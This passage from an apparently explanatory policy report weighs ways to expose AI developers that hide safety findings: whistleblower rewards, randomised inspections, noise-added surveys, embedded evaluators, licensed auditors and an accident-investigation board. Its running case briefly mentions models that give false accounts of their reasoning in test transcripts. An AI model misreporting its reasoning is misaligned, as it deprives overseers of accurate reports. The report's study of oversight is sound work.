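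A reward that large would attract weak claims. A tip with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $60 million is worth $6,000 on average, far more than it costs to have a chatbot write one. Beri and Baker propose handling a flood of tips with enough staff and money to sift them. The office could also require first-hand information and cap the reward. With a cap of $2 million, the same tip would be worth $200 on average.

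A cap on rewards might also discourage honest insiders. Most of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seemed to have moral motives, but some of the people who stayed silent might have spoken for a larger reward. The best evidence for rewards comes from finance, where the SEC's programme led to more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Many securities violations produce financial records that an official can check, but a manager's reasons for leaving out a test result may be much harder to prove.

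### Why a regulator should sometimes inspect without a report

A regulator that inspects only after a report gives away the fact that somebody talked. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, worked out how a manager could exploit this and how a regulator should respond. Applied to the running case, their model has four steps:

1. The regulator announces how often it will inspect after a report and how often it will inspect without one.
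2. The manager decides whether to conceal the finding, and threatens to punish the insider if an inspection takes place.
3. The insider decides whether to report.
4. The regulator inspects, or doesn't, at the announced rates, and the manager carries out the threat if there is an inspection.

If a regulator inspects after every report and never otherwise, an inspection proves that the insider reported. When the manager threatens severe retaliation, the insider stays silent and no inspection takes place. The manager never has to carry out the threat, so making it has no downside for the manager.

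Now suppose that the regulator also inspects with probability s when nobody has reported. Let a be what the insider gains from an inspection after reporting, b what they gain from one after staying silent, and r the harm from the manager's punishment. The insider reports if:

*a − r ≥ s(b − r), which means r ≤ (a − sb) / (1 − s)*

To silence the insider, the manager has to threaten slightly more than this. But the manager must now carry out the threat whenever a random inspection happens, even though the insider said nothing. Punishing people is risky, since they may sue or a valuable team may fall apart.

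One of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's examples sets a at 4 and b at 1. The manager gains 5 from the misconduct, loses 10 if an inspector finds it and pays 20 for each unit of punishment. The expected cost of silencing the insider is therefore s × (10 + 20r). If the regulator inspects after every report, the results are:

| Inspections without a report | Punishment needed to silence the insider | Manager's expected cost | What the manager does |
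|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.0 | 0 | Conceals and silences |
| 5% of the time | 4.2 | 4.7 | Conceals and silences, because the gain is 5 |
| 10% of the time | 4.3 | 9.7 | Doesn't conceal |

In the last row, the manager could instead conceal the finding and let the insider report it, but would then lose 10 and gain only 5.

The regulator's response therefore has to be partly random, but it can still act on every report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that ignoring some reports can reduce the number of inspections of innocent people. In this example, a regulator that acted on every report would also need to inspect about 5.4% of the time when there was no report. If it acted on only half of the reports, that figure would fall to 5.2%. The reduction is tiny, and ignoring a report about a dangerous model would be hard to defend. Chassang and Padró i Miquel acknowledge that a government may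 prefer to act on every report so that nobody suspects it of protecting wrongdoers.

California could apply the idea by announcing that it will fully check one in ten of the developers' summaries, chosen at random. Suppose that managers in the running case think there is a 20% chance that somebody has reported them. If officials never made random checks, a demand for the test log would prove that somebody had. If officials checked 10% of summaries at random, a demand would raise the managers' estimate to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%. If they checked half, it would rise to 33%. Checking one summary in ten would therefore give the insider only modest cover, and officials would probably need new powers to do it.

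Innocent companies would have to put up with some inspections. The cover would also protect an insider who made a false report, so officials would still have to judge the evidence. Chassang and Padró i Miquel give one encouraging example from Britain, where the panel that reviewed company accounts began investigating some companies without waiting for a complaint. Complaints rose from about 4 a year in 1999–2004 to about 50 a year in 2005–2011. They call this only suggestive, because the rise could have other causes.

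Their model also shows why the number of complaints can be misleading. A regulator that receives none may be dealing with honest companies or frightened employees. The regulator can learn more by raising both inspection rates in the same proportion, say from 40% and 4% to 80% and 8%. If the share of teams with a complaint then falls from 30% to 18%, misconduct must have stopped in at least 12% of teams, because insiders' reasons for reporting have otherwise stayed the same. This would work better with hundreds of teams than with a handful of AI developers.

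### The noise-added survey

Randomness can also be added to employees' recorded answers. In a noise-added survey, software changes some "no" answers to "yes" at random and never changes a "yes". An employee whose recorded answer is "yes" can always say the software changed it.

Suppose that the software changes 20% of "no" answers and that 28% of the records say "yes". If t is the share of people who really answered "yes":

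*0.28 = t + 0.2 × (1 − t), so t = (0.28 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.10*

The true rate is 10%. The chance that a particular recorded "yes" is real is 0.10/0.28, or about 36%. The surveyor can therefore estimate how common a problem is without knowing who reported it.

An older method asks people to add the noise themselves, for example by rolling a die in private to decide whether to answer truthfully. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, note that people often ignore the instruction and give the safest answer. They had software change the answers instead, and tested this with workers at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh.

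Interviewers phoned the workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, researchers randomly assigned 2,245 workers to nine groups. Interviewers asked some groups directly and told others that the system would automatically record one in five answers as "yes". The groups also differed in whether interviewers spent extra time building trust and whether they asked for the supervisor's name.

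VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) gives these results, with the noise already removed from the second column:

| Type of harassment | Asked directly | Noise-added survey |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 13.6% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 7.7% |

In a conference abstract with the same title as the 2022 paper, Gonzalez-Torres, Boudreau and colleagues (2025) put the increases at 45% for threats, 290% for physical harassment and 271% for sexual harassment. These figures differ slightly from what the table implies because they are statistically adjusted. In the abstract, building trust and leaving out the supervisor's name had no clear effect. The 2022 version found that leaving out the name helped with two of the three types, so that result was fragile. Noise had a large effect in every version.

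Nobody checked the individual reports. Boudreau and colleagues assume that no worker falsely claimed to have been harassed. This is plausible where reporting carries a heavy stigma, but less so at an AI company, where an employee might falsely answer "yes" because they want stricter regulation.

The experiment also gives evidence against relying only on escrows. VoxDev reports that among teams where at least one worker reported physical harassment, only 14% had a second worker who did. The figure was 17% for threats and 8% for sexual harassment. An escrow that waited for two reports of the same type from one team would have missed most cases.

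### What carries over to a small safety team

The same survey gives much less precise results in a small group. If the true rate is 10% and the software changes each "no" independently, the typical error caused by the noise is:

| People surveyed | Typical error (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15 percentage points |
| 60 | 6 percentage points |
| 2,000 | 1 percentage point |

A team of ten has an 89% chance of at least one recorded "yes" even if everybody answered "no". Boudreau and colleagues reduced the error by fixing the number of changes at two in every group of ten. But as they acknowledge, this protects people less if the data leak. If three of the ten records are "yes", anyone who sees them knows that at least one is real.

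Concealment also differs from harassment because few people may know about it. If only three of the 60 employees who could open the test log knew of the omission, the true rate would be at most 5%, which is less than the typical error, so the survey would probably miss the case.

Those three employees would also get less protection than a factory worker. A recorded "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 5 (1/0.2), so it would raise a manager's estimate of the chance that an employee had answered "yes" from 10% to 36%, or from 50% to 83% if the manager already suspected that employee.

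A noise-added survey would therefore work better across a whole company or industry, with an independent body asking the questions and keeping the individual records. A developer that ran the survey itself could press its staff to answer "no". The independent body could ask, "In the past year, has your company left a safety finding out of a report that should have included it?" Regulators would know to look more closely at a developer with a high rate of "yes" answers, but the survey would not identify the omitted findings or the managers responsible.

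VoxDev suggests that an organisation can respond to a noisy record with a mild measure, such as training the manager, but should investigate further before dismissing anyone. Similarly, under the action thresholds from the running case, a regulator at 36% could justify asking questions and preserving records, but not ordering the company to pause use of its model.

### Embedded evaluators and licensed auditors

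An embedded evaluator could have seen the 12 transcripts soon after the testers produced them and compared them with the summary before it went to the state, so the insider might not have needed to report anything. Managers could have seen from access logs what the evaluator had read, and the public would have learned only what the contract allowed.

By late 2026 companies had promised far more of this than the law required:

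| Stage | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Promised | On 12 September Sam Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". On 29 September OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies undertook to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Enacted | SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't make them use any. The EU AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model |
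| Working | METR and Redwood had completed one short investigation at OpenAI. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, but without access to Slack |

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but companies accepted it voluntarily. Koch argues that under such an arrangement a developer "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". He co-founded Third Opinion, and one of his co-authors co-founded Psst, so the article comes partly from people who offer insiders an alternative to trusting the company. His criticism is still fair, because a company that can end an evaluator's contract can also influence what the evaluator looks for.

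The company's staff also have to feel free to talk. Koch reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI gives a different account of the dismissals. A written rule about what employees may tell an evaluator would help prevent such disputes.

An evaluator could protect trade secrets by accepting the same limits as the inspection proposed in the running case. The confidentiality agreement should allow the evaluator to report suspected concealment to the attorney general. The law should also protect evaluators who do so, since SB 53 doesn't.

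A licensing system would give auditors a public duty in addition to their contractual ones. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. The bill had not become law when California enacted SB 53 that September. In the running case, a licensed auditor could check the summary against the test log every quarter, and would risk losing its licence if it missed the gap.

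If developers choose and pay their own auditors, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. Good evidence for a remedy comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013 on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

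An AI regulator could copy all three measures, although it would have fewer qualified auditors to choose from. It is also harder to recheck a manager's decision to leave something out than to remeasure smoke from a chimney, so the auditors would need access to messages as well as test results.

### An accident-investigation board

In 2017, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board similar to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents in the United States but doesn't regulate airlines or punish anyone. The transportation board can demand records, and it invites manufacturers and airlines to supply technical experts but keeps out their lawyers and insurers. Federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide their mistakes from it.

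Such a board would suit the Hugging Face attack better than the running case. After the attack, it could have demanded OpenAI's logs without waiting for an invitation, decided for itself which dates to cover, and published what it found. The running case involves no accident, so the board would probably never open an inquiry.

Under a separate aviation scheme, pilots and other staff can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes names before sharing the information. If the insider used a similar scheme, other developers could learn that models sometimes give false accounts of their reasoning. But the scheme would do little to establish whether these managers hid the finding, because it would remove the details that identify them.

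The closest American precedent in computing is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022. The board had no power to compel evidence, but it still exposed something close to concealment. In a 2024 report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, it criticised the company for leaving an inaccurate public statement about the likely cause uncorrected for months. Microsoft corrected the statement only after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The government dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, so an AI board would need members whom a new administration couldn't easily remove.

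Companies would object that rivals' experts might learn their secrets during an investigation. The board could invite only the developer involved and the victims, and withhold design details that readers don't need. If the board relied on the developer's experts, however, they could steer it away from awkward evidence, so it should have its own technical staff and write its conclusions without the company. Aviation investigations often take more than a year. A developer may have replaced the model by then, so an AI board should publish the basic facts within weeks, as the aviation board usually does.

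### What each design repairs

| Design | Weakness it repairs | Evidence for it by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third Opinion or a hotline | Insiders can't tell whether a finding is serious | Third Opinion shows that such a service can be set up; AIWI's description gives no results |
| Independent recipient | Insiders can't lawfully show documents to outside experts | A proposal in the 2024 letter |
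| Information escrow | Nobody wants to report first | At least one match in Psst's first year; the Bangladesh results suggest that many cases would never match |
| Whistleblower office with rewards | Insiders risk their careers for nothing, and nobody has the staff to check tips | More than $4 billion in SEC penalties; no results from AI |
| Random inspections | An inspection reveals that somebody talked | A mathematical model and a suggestive rise in British complaints |
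| Noise-added survey | Employees fear that someone will trace their answers | A large randomised experiment on harassment; weak for small teams |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders see too little, too late | The METR and Redwood investigation; OpenAI's later agreements are too new to judge |
| Licensed auditors | Companies can choose which evidence to disclose | The Gujarat experiment, if auditors don't depend on the companies they check |
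| Accident-investigation board | The company decides what an inquiry covers | A long record in aviation and one revealing report on Microsoft |
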